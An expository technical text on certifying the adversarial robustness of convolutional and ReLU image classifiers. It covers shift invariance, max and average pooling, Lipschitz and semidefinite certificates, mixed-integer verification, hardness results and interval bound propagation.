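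The proof averages the score over shifts. For any weight vector $w$, now as long as the signal, the average of $w \cdot x$ over all $d$ shifts of $x$ is $(\sum_i w_i)\,\bar{x}$. If $w$ separates two signals $x$ and $u$ in every position, it must also separate these averages. The lowest score among the shifts of $u$ therefore exceeds the highest among the shifts of $x$ by at most

$$\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)(\bar{u} - \bar{x}).$$

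Singla and colleagues measure the gap between classes in Euclidean distance, so they take $w$ to have Euclidean length 1. The sum of its weights is then at most $\sqrt{d}$, and equal weights reach that value. For ℓ∞, the constraint is $\|w\|_1 = 1$ instead, and the sum is at most 1. Equal weights again reach the maximum, and the ℓ∞ gap is the difference between the means.

Their example has one image per class, a white dot (1) or a black dot (−1) on a grey background (0). An unrestricted linear classifier can put all its weight on the pixel with the dot, so each image is at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary. A shift-invariant linear classifier has to use the mean pixel value, which is $1/d$ for the image with the white dot and $-1/d$ for the one with the black dot.

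| Linear classifier | Euclidean distance to the boundary | ℓ∞ distance to the boundary | ℓ∞ distance for 28 × 28 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shift-invariant | $1/\sqrt{d}$ | $1/d$ | 1/784 ≈ 0.0013 |

The loss is much greater in ℓ∞, because a uniform change of brightness moves the mean the most for a given perturbation size. One step in an 8-bit image scaled to the range from −1 to 1 is about six times as large as 0.0013, so darkening 128 of the 784 pixels by a single step is enough to change the white dot's classification to black.

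Shift invariance accounts for only a factor of two in the 784-fold loss in radius, and the restriction to a linear score accounts for the rest. The sum of the largest and smallest pixel values is a nonlinear shift-invariant score that equals 1 for a white dot and −1 for a black dot, wherever they are. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can lower the white dot's score only to 1 − 2ε, so the radius is 0.5. No shift-invariant classifier can have a radius above 0.5 at both images, because a white dot in one place and a black dot in another differ by at most 1 in any pixel, and their midpoint is 0.5 from each.

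### What training prefers when there is no pooling

A linear convolutional network with sufficiently long filters can represent any linear classifier if it has no pooling layer and its final layer has a separate weight for every position. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) studies which of these classifiers training produces when the model has more weights than training examples and many classifiers fit the training data perfectly.

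Among linear classifiers that separate the data, the one with the largest ℓ∞ radius around its training points solves

$$\min_{w,b} \|w\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 \ \text{for all } i.$$

Other threat models lead to other norms. Faghri and colleagues combined this known equivalence with results on the solution each training method approaches when run indefinitely. For a linear model without a bias term, gradient descent approaches the classifier most robust in Euclidean distance. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, approaches the one most robust in ℓ∞. Training with an ℓ1 penalty whose coefficient shrinks towards zero approaches the same classifier as coordinate descent. In experiments on synthetic data, the differences between the methods grew with the ratio of weights to examples.

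For almost all separable datasets, and under conditions on the step size and convergence, gradient descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network approaches a different classifier, the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm of Fourier coefficients, $\|\mathcal{F}(w)\|_1$. The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, and the coefficients measure how much of each frequency the signal contains. This classifier is the most robust to perturbations that stay below a limit at every frequency. Faghri and colleagues point out that these perturbations include changes confined to a few pixels.

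A uniform change of brightness is a bad case for this guarantee because it is concentrated in a single frequency. Under the unitary Fourier transform, shifting all $d$ pixels by ε produces a coefficient of $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$. A guaranteed radius of $r$ in the Fourier domain therefore gives an ℓ∞ radius of only $r/\sqrt{d}$ in pixel space, or $r/28$ for an MNIST-sized signal.

The two-dot example shows that the Fourier criterion may leave the ℓ∞ radius largely undetermined. One classifier puts a weight of 1 on the dot's pixel and 0 elsewhere, and another puts a weight of 1 on every pixel. Both give the white dot a score of 1, and both have $\|\mathcal{F}(w)\|_1 = \sqrt{d}$, the lowest possible value. They tie on the criterion that gradient descent favours, but the first has an ℓ∞ radius of 1 and the second has a radius of $1/d$.

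All these guarantees also apply only around the training points, as Faghri and colleagues acknowledge. A new image may lie much closer to the boundary, so certifying it requires a separate calculation.

### Shift invariance in trained networks

Practical networks put a nonlinear function such as ReLU between convolution and pooling. Singla and colleagues proved that, in at least one idealised setting, such networks still rely on the mean to classify the dots. Infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent behave like kernel regression, a method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity to each training example. Theorem 2 applies this result to two-layer ReLU networks without bias terms, trained on one image $x$ and its negative $-x$.

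For the fully connected network, in which every hidden unit sees the whole input, let $k(z, x)$ be the similarity of a test input $z$ to $x$. The network's output is proportional to $k(z, x) - k(z, -x)$. Each similarity is a nonlinear function of the angle between the inputs, but the nonlinear parts cancel:

$$k(z, x) - k(z, -x) = 2\, z \cdot x.$$

The decision boundary is therefore a flat plane at right angles to $x$, the best possible one in Euclidean distance. The convolutional network with global average pooling has a similarity that averages $k$ over all pairs of patches from the two images. The same cancellation happens in every pair, which leaves

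$$\frac{2q}{d^2}\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big),$$

where $q$ is the patch size. The network is once again a threshold on the mean. The theorem assumes that the kernel can tell the two training images apart, which fails when their means are zero.

With bias terms, the architecture can avoid this outcome. ReLU units that respond only to values above 0.5 or below −0.5 would ignore small changes to the grey background, giving the network the optimal radius of 0.5. The theorem describes what a particular kind of training finds without bias terms, but real networks of finite width behaved as it predicts. The smallest Euclidean perturbation that an attack found had a length of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for the convolutional network and close to 1 for the fully connected one.

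Singla and colleagues then used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST to compare fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers to convolutional networks with one convolution, circular padding and global average pooling. They attacked both with ten steps of PGD from a single random start, in ℓ∞ and in Euclidean distance. Both had similar accuracy on unaltered images, but the fully connected networks lost less accuracy under attack, especially at large ε.

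A second experiment comes closer to isolating the cause. It used one convolutional layer with 1,000 filters, each as large as an MNIST image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is a fully connected network with 1,000 hidden units. More circular padding lets the filters fit in more positions and makes the network more shift-invariant. The consistency score is the percentage of images whose predicted label stays the same after a random shift.

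| Padding | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift consistency (%) | 18.06 | 18.08 | 15.13 | 21.67 | 29.83 | 38.40 | 71.45 | 97.80 |

The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to PGD in both norms. All the networks had the same number and size of filters, so this is better evidence than the paper's comparisons between large architectures. For example, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, was less shift-invariant and more robust on ImageNet than newer networks, but it differs from them in many other ways.

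All of these results come from attacks, not certificates, and ten steps of PGD is a weak attack by later standards. A stronger one could lower the two curves by different amounts. Convolutional networks can also be fragile without global pooling. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) analyses networks with random weights whose last layer has a separate weight for each position.

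Singla and colleagues also found a case where the convolutional network is more robust. They built two synthetic datasets of signals with 2,000 values, each with $n$ mutually orthogonal signals per class. One dataset contained random signals, and the other contained sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. The table gives the average Euclidean distance to the adversarial examples that their attack found.

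| Signals | Network | $n = 50$ | $n = 100$ | $n = 200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random | Convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves | Fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves | Convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

Their explanation is that shifting a random signal produces vectors in many new directions, and a shift-invariant network must classify these vectors correctly too. A shifted sine wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine at the same frequency, so shifting it adds no new dimensions. They also tested fully connected networks on signals that shared a component with the rest of their class, which widened the gap between the classes. Robustness rose with the gap and, once the gap was large, hardly depended on $n$. They tentatively concluded that dimension affects robustness by changing the gap.

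The waves all have zero mean, so by Theorem 1 no shift-invariant linear classifier can separate them. The convolutional network's advantage on this dataset must therefore come from its nonlinearity.

### One filter with global max pooling

Max pooling makes a network nonlinear even when every layer before it is linear. The sum of the largest and smallest pixel, which worked well on the dots, is a small network of this kind. It has two one-pixel filters, with weights 1 and −1, and subtracts the second pooled output from the first.

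For a single filter, the pooled output is

$$h(x) = \max_i \; w \cdot x_{[i]},$$

where $x_{[i]}$ is the part of the signal in window $i$. A maximum of linear functions is convex, and for this one the difficulty of finding the worst attack depends on its direction.

An attacker who wants to raise $h$ needs only one window to score highly. Moving every value in the leading window by ε in the direction of its weight's sign reaches the Lipschitz limit, so the highest output is exactly

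$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} h(x + \delta) = h(x) + \varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can raise each window's score by a different amount, so the attacker computes the best achievable score for each window and takes the highest.

To lower $h$, the attacker has to push down all the high-scoring windows at once. If the windows do not overlap, each has its own pixels and the lowest output is $h(x) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Overlapping windows share pixels, and one window may need a shared pixel to rise while another needs it to fall. The best compromise is the solution of a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

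$$\min_{t,\,\delta} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot (x + \delta)_{[i]} \le t \ \text{for all } i, \qquad -\varepsilon \le \delta_j \le \varepsilon \ \text{for all } j.$$

For a 28-by-28 image and a 5-by-5 filter without padding, this program has 785 variables and 576 window constraints, which is small for a standard solver.

With the filter (1, −1), stride 1 and no padding, both windows of the signal (1, 0.5, 0) output 0.5, so $h(x) = 0.5$. If ε = 0.1 and pixel values have no limits, changing the signal to (1.1, 0.4, 0) raises the output to 0.7, the highest possible value. The Lipschitz lower bound is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, but no attack reaches it, because the middle value would have to be 0.6 for the first window and 0.4 for the second. The true minimum is 0.4, at the signal (0.9, 0.5, 0.1).

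That minimum follows from averaging the two outputs. Their maximum is at least their average, which is $(x_1 - x_3)/2$ because the middle value cancels. No perturbation of size 0.1 can bring this average below (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4, so the maximum is also at least 0.4.

The same idea gives a certificate for any filter. Choose non-negative weights $\lambda_i$ for the windows that add up to 1, and write $w^{(i)}$ for the filter placed at window $i$ with zeros elsewhere. The maximum is at least the weighted average, so

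$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} h(x + \delta) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i z_i - \varepsilon \Big\| \sum_i \lambda_i w^{(i)} \Big\|_1.$$

Putting all the weight on the leading window gives the Lipschitz bound. Spreading the weight over several windows can lower the ℓ1 norm because overlapping filters partly cancel. By linear programming duality, the best choice of $\lambda$ makes the two sides equal. The cancellation that made the product bound loose for average pooling helps the defender here, who can choose how to average.

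The gradient-sign attack also fails on this example. The two windows are tied, so the gradient follows only one of them. If it follows the first, the attack changes the signal to (0.9, 0.6, 0), and the second window's output rises to 0.6, which raises the score the attack was meant to lower. Repeated small steps of decreasing size would approach the true minimum, since a convex function has no other local minima.

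If a classifier reports a pattern when $h(x)$ exceeds a threshold, a formula is enough to prove that no perturbation of a given size can make an absent pattern appear. Proving that none can hide a present pattern takes a linear program or a looser bound, such as a Lipschitz certificate. With a threshold of 0.35, the Lipschitz certificate for the input (1, 0.5, 0) has a radius of 0.075, but the smallest perturbation that hides the pattern has size 0.15.

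With several filters, the sum of their pooled outputs is still convex if all the final weights are positive, and a linear program can still find its minimum. The maximum becomes harder to find because the attacker has to choose a window for each filter, and the best perturbations for the chosen windows may conflict on pixels they share. If the final weights have mixed signs, the sum is no longer convex in general, and neither the minimum nor the maximum is easy to find. Networks designed to stay convex through many layers avoid this problem by restricting their weights.

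### Average or max pooling under noise

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, argue that large feature maps improve robustness with average pooling but not with max pooling. Their analysis concerns random noise. It assumes that the noise changes the entries of an $H \times W$ feature map independently, with mean zero, and that every change lies between $a$ and $b$. With average pooling, the probability that the pooled value moves by γ or more is at most $p$ if

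$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2HW\gamma^2}{(b-a)^2}\right) \le p.$$

Suppose the entries change by at most 0.1 in either direction and γ is 0.05. The left side is about 0.27 for a 4-by-4 map and 0.0007 for an 8-by-8 map. For max pooling, the condition is

$$\frac{(b-a)\sqrt{\log\sqrt{2HW}}}{\gamma} \le p,$$

and its left side grows with the size of the map.

The second condition is too weak to support the comparison. For any map with four or more entries, the square root exceeds 1, so the condition can hold only if γ exceeds $b - a$, which is more than any entry can change. The inequality is valid, but it doesn't show how max pooling behaves at smaller thresholds. Xu and colleagues provide better support with a test that fed uniform noise into randomly initialised networks. As the feature map grew, the disturbance shrank after average pooling and increased after max pooling.

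Neither result carries over to a worst-case attack, because its changes are not independent. Making every pixel brighter by ε changes the average-pooled output of a linear filter by $\varepsilon\,|\sum_k w_k|$, however large the feature map is. However, Xu and colleagues reported better accuracy under attack after enlarging the feature maps of several standard networks, by upsampling the images or reducing the strides. Accuracy on unaltered images also improved, so greater robustness may not fully explain the gain under attack.

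### Bounds passed back through deeper networks

Most convolutional networks stack several convolutions with ReLU and pooling in between, so the exact methods for one filter no longer apply. Peck, Roels and colleagues (2017), in *Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations*, derived bounds for such networks one layer at a time, working backwards from the output. For each type of layer, they gave a lower bound on how much the layer's input must change to produce a given change in its output. Applying these bounds layer by layer back to the network's input gives a perturbation size below which the network's answer cannot change. They covered fully connected layers, convolutions with ReLU, and max pooling, and tested the bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

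The bounds took little compute but were very small. One of the paper's conference reviewers noted that the perturbations found by the gradient-sign attack were several orders of magnitude larger. The reviewer suggested that either the bounds at each layer were loose or the attack was too weak to find the smallest perturbations, and asked for stronger attacks to determine which. Composing layers can produce a large gap even when each layer's constant is exact, as in a two-layer example with the filter (1, −1).

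One way to reduce the gap is to bound how fast the network's output can change near the given input instead of everywhere. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) compares the two approaches on example images, using Euclidean distance. The local constant increased the certified distance from 0.00051 to 0.052 for an MNIST network, a factor of about 100, and from 0.00039 to 0.0042 for a CIFAR-10 network, a factor of about 11. Even 0.052 is a small distance for an image. Changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.002, about half the smallest step in an 8-bit file, gives a Euclidean distance of 0.056.

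## Networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units

Layer-by-layer bounds are loose partly because they don't account for which hidden units can be active on the same input. This effect is simple enough to study directly in a network with one hidden layer.

A ReLU unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. It is inactive when $z$ is negative and active when $z$ is positive. With $m$ such units, the correct class's score minus a rival's is

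$$f(x) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

Each unit switches on or off at the hyperplane $w_i \cdot x + b_i = 0$. These hyperplanes divide the input space into regions. Within each region, the same units are active, so the network is linear and its gradient is the sum of $v_i w_i$ over the active units.

Finding the worst attack therefore requires a search over activation patterns. For each pattern, a linear program finds the lowest value of $f$ among the inputs in the ball that produce that pattern. The lowest of these values is the exact minimum of $f$ over the ball, but 500 units have $2^{500}$ patterns, about $10^{150}$.

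Some patterns contain no input at all. Take a network with a single input value:

$$f(x) = 0.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x - 1).$$

The network $f(x) = 0.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x - 1)$ equals $x + 1.5$ below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and $x - 0.5$ above 1. Two units have four possible activation patterns, but only three occur here, because both units could be active only if $x were both above 1 and below −1. At $x = 0$ the exact certified radius is 1.5, because the nearest zero of $f$ is at −1.5. PGD started at 0 would never reach that point, since the gradient at 0 is zero.

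### Why the exact problem is hard

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies a given list of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Deciding whether an ℓ∞ attack towards one rival class exists is a problem of this form. The input constraints keep the input inside the ℓ∞ ball, and the output constraint requires the rival class's score to be at least as high as the correct class's.

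The problem is in NP because running the network once is enough to check a proposed input. To show that it is NP-hard, Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three true-or-false entries to be true. If the entries have values $q_1, q_2, q_3$ of 0 or 1, then

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

is 1 for a satisfied clause and 0 otherwise. The sum over $n$ clauses reaches $n$ only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. Further units have to keep each input near 0 or 1. For this purpose the paper computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\eta - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1 + \eta)$ for a small η and requires the result to lie between 0 and η. As printed, the condition fails to do its job, because $x = 0.5$ also meets it. Requiring the result to equal η repairs the proof, since only 0 and 1 then qualify.

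These extra output constraints are not part of an ordinary robustness question, which might have been easier. A construction in Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that it is not. Give each vertex of a graph one input value between 0 and 1, and each edge two ReLU units:

$$g(x) = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - x_j) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j - x_i)\big] = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} |x_i - x_j|.$$

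The allowed inputs form the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around a uniform grey. With all other inputs fixed, $g$ is convex in each input, so it is largest at one of that input's two limits. Some corner of the cube is therefore a worst case. At a corner, $g$ counts the edges that join a 0 to a 1, so maximizing it is the NP-hard problem MaxCut. A smaller ball around the same grey only scales the maximum down, so a small ε does not make the problem easier. Minimizing $g$ is easy, however, because the output weights are all positive, which makes $g$ convex.

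### Exact verification by mixed-integer programming

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe the network with linear constraints and one variable $a$, restricted to 0 or 1, for each unit whose state the attacker can change. If the unit's input $z$ can range from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, its output $h$ must satisfy

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le ua, \qquad h \le z - l(1 - a).$$

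Setting $a = 0$ forces $h = 0$, and setting $a = 1$ forces $h = z$. The solver first lets every $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program and gives a valid lower bound on the margin. If that bound is too loose to decide whether the input is robust, the solver fixes one $a$ at 0 and then at 1 and repeats the process for each case, discarding cases that a bound has already shown to be safe. In the first hidden layer, the limits $l$ and $u$ are exactly $w_i \cdot x + b_i \mp \varepsilon\|w_i\|_1$ when pixel limits don't restrict the perturbation. If both have the same sign, the unit is stable and needs no $a$.

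Running time depends more on the number of unstable units than on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues determined whether each of the 10,000 MNIST test images could be misclassified at ε = 0.1 by a convolutional network with 4,804 units, of which about 121 were unstable for a typical image. Each image took 3.5 seconds on average. The exact adversarial error was 4.38%, while PGD had found errors on 4.11% of the images. The network had been trained to minimise a bound based on linear programs, which tends to make units stable.

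### A certificate from the gradient

Raghunathan and colleagues avoided the search over patterns by bounding how fast $f$ can change. Their certificate for one hidden layer takes four steps.

1. **Bound the change by the gradient.** Averaging the gradient along the straight line from $x$ to any point $x'$ in the ball gives the general bound for nonlinear functions:
$$f(x') \ge f(x) - \varepsilon \max_{\tilde{x} \text{ in the ball}} \|\nabla f(\tilde{x})\|_1.$$

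2. **Free the activations.** The gradient at any point is $\sum_i s_i v_i w_i$, where $s_i$ is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. Instead of working out which patterns occur in the ball, let every $s_i$ take any value from 0 to 1.

3. **Write the norm as a choice of signs.** The ℓ1 norm of a vector is the largest value of its product with a vector $t$ whose entries lie between −1 and 1. The quantity to bound is now
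$$\max_{s \in [0,1]^m,\; t \in [-1,1]^d} \; \sum_i s_i v_i\,(t \cdot w_i).$$
This is a quadratic problem because it multiplies the unknowns $s$ and $t$. It is not convex, and it closely resembles MaxCut.

4. **Relax the quadratic problem.** Substitute $s_i = (1 + r_i)/2$, so that $r_i$ also runs from −1 to 1, and stack 1, $t$ and $r$ into a vector $y$ of length $D = d + m + 1$. The objective becomes $\tfrac14 y^\top M y$ for a matrix $M$ built from the weights. It depends on $y$ only through the products $y_i y_j$, which form a matrix $P = yy^\top$. Now allow any matrix $P$ that has no negative eigenvalues and no diagonal entry above 1, whether or not it comes from a single vector $y$.

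The result is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle. If its optimum, including the factor of ¼, is $B$, then $f(x') \ge f(x) - \varepsilon B$ and the certified radius is $f(x)/B$. The matrix $M$ printed in the paper is slightly wrong because it pairs the constant 1 with $r$, while the substitution in step 4 pairs it with $t$. For a single unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, the printed version gives $B = 1$, although the gradient's ℓ1 norm reaches 2.

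$B$ depends on neither the input nor the biases. It is an upper bound on the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of the difference between two scores, so each pair of classes needs only one semidefinite program, which makes 45 programs for ten classes. Each program took about ten minutes, and computing certificates for every test image from the results then took almost no further computation.

### Two units that are never active together

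In the one-input example, the two units contribute $s_1$ and $s_2$ to the slope. The sign of $s_2$ is positive because the second unit's input and output weights are both −1. Step 2 allows $s_1 = s_2 = 1$, so the bound on the slope is 2. The true slope never exceeds 1, because no input activates both units. The semidefinite relaxation adds no further error.

At $x = 0$ this gives a certified radius of 0.5/2 = 0.25, a sixth of the true radius, 1.5. Using the exact Lipschitz constant would raise it only to 0.5. The rest of the gap remains because the certificate uses one slope for the whole input space, although the function is flat between −1 and 1.

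The method captures some cancellation that a product of layer constants misses. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$, the product is 2, but the slope in step 2 is $s_1 - s_2$, which is at most 1 in absolute value, and this bound is exact. The bound becomes very loose when the function is extended to a staircase, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2) - \cdots$. With 500 units, the true slope is never above 1, but step 2 allows the 250 rising units to be on while the others are off, which gives a bound of 250.

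A theorem of Grothendieck limits the error from the relaxation in step 4 to a factor of less than 1.79, whatever the number of units. If a certificate is very loose, most of the looseness must therefore come from the earlier steps.

### Training against the dual

Solving 45 semidefinite programs after every training update would be far too slow. Raghunathan and colleagues instead used the dual problem, which replaces the maximum over $P$ with a minimum over a vector $c$:

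$$\max_P \langle M, P\rangle = \min_c \Big[ D\,\lambda^+_{\max}\big(M - \mathrm{diag}(c)\big) + \sum_i \max(c_i, 0) \Big].$$

Here $\langle M, P\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\lambda^+_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all are negative. Every choice of $c$ gives a valid upper bound because we can split $M$ into $M - \mathrm{diag}(c)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(c)$ and bound each part separately. The diagonal entries of $P$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most $D$, so the first part contributes at most $D\lambda^+_{\max}$ and the second at most the sum of the positive $c_i$.

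Training can therefore adjust $c$ together with the network's weights, without having to solve for the best $c$. The loss function adds the bracketed expression for each pair of classes to the ordinary classification loss, and each update needs only the leading eigenvectors of a few matrices. The final values of $c$ gave certificates almost as good as those from solving the programs fully.

This training produced the MNIST network whose error cannot exceed 35% under any attack at ε = 0.1. The network has 500 hidden units and an error of 4.2% on unaltered images. PGD with five random restarts raised the error to 15% according to the paper's table and 16% according to its text.

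Raghunathan and colleagues compared the certificate with two simpler bounds, which multiply the Euclidean sizes of the two layers by $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. One uses the first layer's largest singular value, which is the most the layer can stretch a vector, and the other uses its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Both were looser than the semidefinite bound on all five networks in the study. Networks trained to keep these norms small had PGD errors above 35%, higher than the error any attack could cause on the certified network.

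Each certificate was useful mainly for networks trained to satisfy it. For the semidefinite-trained network, Kolter and Wong's bound, which is based on linear programs, gave an upper limit of 99% on adversarial error. For a network of the same shape trained against the linear programming bound, that bound was 26% and the semidefinite bound was 93%. Adversarial training with PGD produced a network with a PGD error of only 11%, but its semidefinite bound was far higher.

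Tjeng and colleagues ran their exact solver on the semidefinite-trained network with a limit of 20 minutes per image and could only place the error between 14.36% and 30.81%. About 298 of the network's 500 units were unstable for a typical image, and the solver took 312 seconds on average, nearly 90 times as long as on the much larger convolutional network. The gradient certificate proved robustness for 372 of the images on which the solver ran out of time, so combining the two methods lowers the upper bound to 27.09%.

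### A relaxation that follows each unit

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, replaced the bound on the gradient with a direct description of the network. The equation $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ holds exactly when

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h(h - z) = 0.$$

The third condition makes $h$ equal to either 0 or $z$, and the first two ensure that it is the larger of the two. The limits on each input can also take a quadratic form, $(x_j - l_j)(x_j - u_j) \le 0$. The relaxation collects all products of the inputs and unit outputs in one matrix and, as before, requires only that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues. Deeper networks need the same constraints for every layer.

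This description uses the ball around the particular input. In the one-input example at $x = 0$, it certifies a radius of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, compared with 0.25 for the gradient certificate. Allowing fractional $a$ in the mixed-integer constraints gives the exact radius of 1.5 in this example. The resulting linear relaxation is the tightest convex description of a single ReLU considered alone.

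The semidefinite relaxation improves on the linear relaxation when several units share inputs. For example, the true maximum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, with both inputs between −ε and ε, is 2ε. The linear relaxation gives 3ε because it lets each unit exceed its true value independently of the other. The semidefinite relaxation gives about 2.41ε because the shared matrix links the two outputs. For networks with random weights of ±1, $d$ inputs and $m$ units, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the linear bound is at least $md/2$, while the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times $m\sqrt{d} + d\sqrt{m}$ with high probability.

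The relaxation was tested on 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.1. The first two networks in the table have one hidden layer of 500 units, and the third has three smaller hidden layers. Apart from the PGD row, the figures are upper bounds on the error under any attack.

| Method | Trained on the gradient certificate | Trained on the linear bound | Trained on PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
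| Gradient certificate | 35% | 93% | not applicable |
| Linear relaxation | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Layer-by-layer semidefinite relaxation | 20% | 20% | 18% |

On these images, the first network's error under the worst attack lies between 15% and 20%, so most of the gap between the original certificate and PGD was due to the certificate being loose. The result in the third column is the bigger advance, because that network was not trained to minimise any bound. Some of the remaining uncertified images may well be vulnerable to a stronger attack. After PGD, the correct class led by an average of 4.5 for certified images but only 1.2 for uncertified ones.

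The improvement required much more computation. The gradient certificate needs one program per pair of classes for the entire dataset, but the new relaxation needs separate programs for every image. These programs took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, so the full MNIST test set would have taken nearly six months. Convolutional networks were impractical because writing a convolution as a fully connected layer made the program too large for standard solvers. Training against the relaxation would have been even slower.

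*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) studies when a semidefinite relaxation is exact. An exact relaxation would allow complete certification of the network in polynomial time. The paper analyses a restricted, least-squares version of the attack and breaks it into a sequence of projection problems.

### Few inputs and random noise

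Recent theory has closed off two ways in which exact certification of shallow networks might have been easier than the NP-completeness result suggests.

Verification is feasible when the number of inputs $d$ is very small, because $m$ units create at most on the order of $m^d$ linear regions and every region can be checked. A better algorithm might have had a running time such as $2^d m^2$, in which the exponent of $m$ does not depend on $d$. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) showed that no such algorithm exists, under standard complexity assumptions, even for one hidden layer. If 3-SAT requires exponential time, as most researchers believe, the exponent of $m$ has to grow in proportion to $d$, and checking all the regions is close to the best possible method.

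Froese and colleagues also proved that computing the exact ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer is NP-hard. This constant is the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient over all inputs, which the gradient certificate bounds from above. Some relaxation is therefore unavoidable in general, but the result does not rule out a much tighter one.

Exact verification of ReLU networks can remain hard even after slight random noise is added to the weights, assuming that randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. The simplex method for linear programs is different, because slight noise removes its worst cases, which explains why it is fast in practice. Soltanalian proves the result for ReLU networks in a technical report of July 2026, by encoding a 3-SAT formula in a network with four ReLU units per clause. The network's maximum over the unit cube is one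 third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. It is NP-hard to tell fully satisfiable formulas from those in which at least a tenth of the clauses must fail, and the gap between the two maxima grows in proportion to the number of clauses. Because of this gap, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$ to every weight changes the correct answer with probability at most $e^{-k/8}$, where $k$ is the number of clauses.

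The theorem is about networks that an adversary designs before the noise is added. Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify, and some are not, since verifying one with thousands of units took 3.5 seconds on average.

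## Convolutional ReLU networks trained with interval bounds

Exact verification is fast when an attacker can switch only a few ReLU units on or off, and training can produce networks with this property. The usual method computes a lower bound on the worst-case margin of each training image and adjusts the weights to raise it. Training recomputes this bound for every image in every pass over the data, so it must be quick to compute. Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a lower and an upper bound for every unit through the network layer by layer, which takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

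### Passing a box through the network

Suppose each input $j$ of a layer lies between $c_j - r_j$ and $c_j + r_j$. These intervals form a box with centre $c$ and radius $r$. For an affine layer $Wx + b$, the outputs lie in a box with

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. If every input has radius ε, the radius of each output is ε times the ℓ1 norm of its weights, as for a linear classifier. Each output's interval is exact on its own, but the box usually also contains combinations of outputs that no input can produce.

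A convolution is an affine layer that applies the same filter $w$ at every position, so the rule takes two convolutions, one with $w$ on the centres and one with $|w|$ on the radii. If all inputs have radius ε, every output has radius $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, except at a zero-padded border, where part of the filter covers constants.

ReLU is non-decreasing, so it maps an input interval $[l, u]$ to the output interval $[\max(l, 0), \max(u, 0)]$. In the last layer, as for a linear classifier, subtracting a rival class's weights from the predicted class's weights before computing the interval can give a tighter bound on the difference between their scores. If the lower bound on this difference is positive for every rival, the prediction is provably robust.

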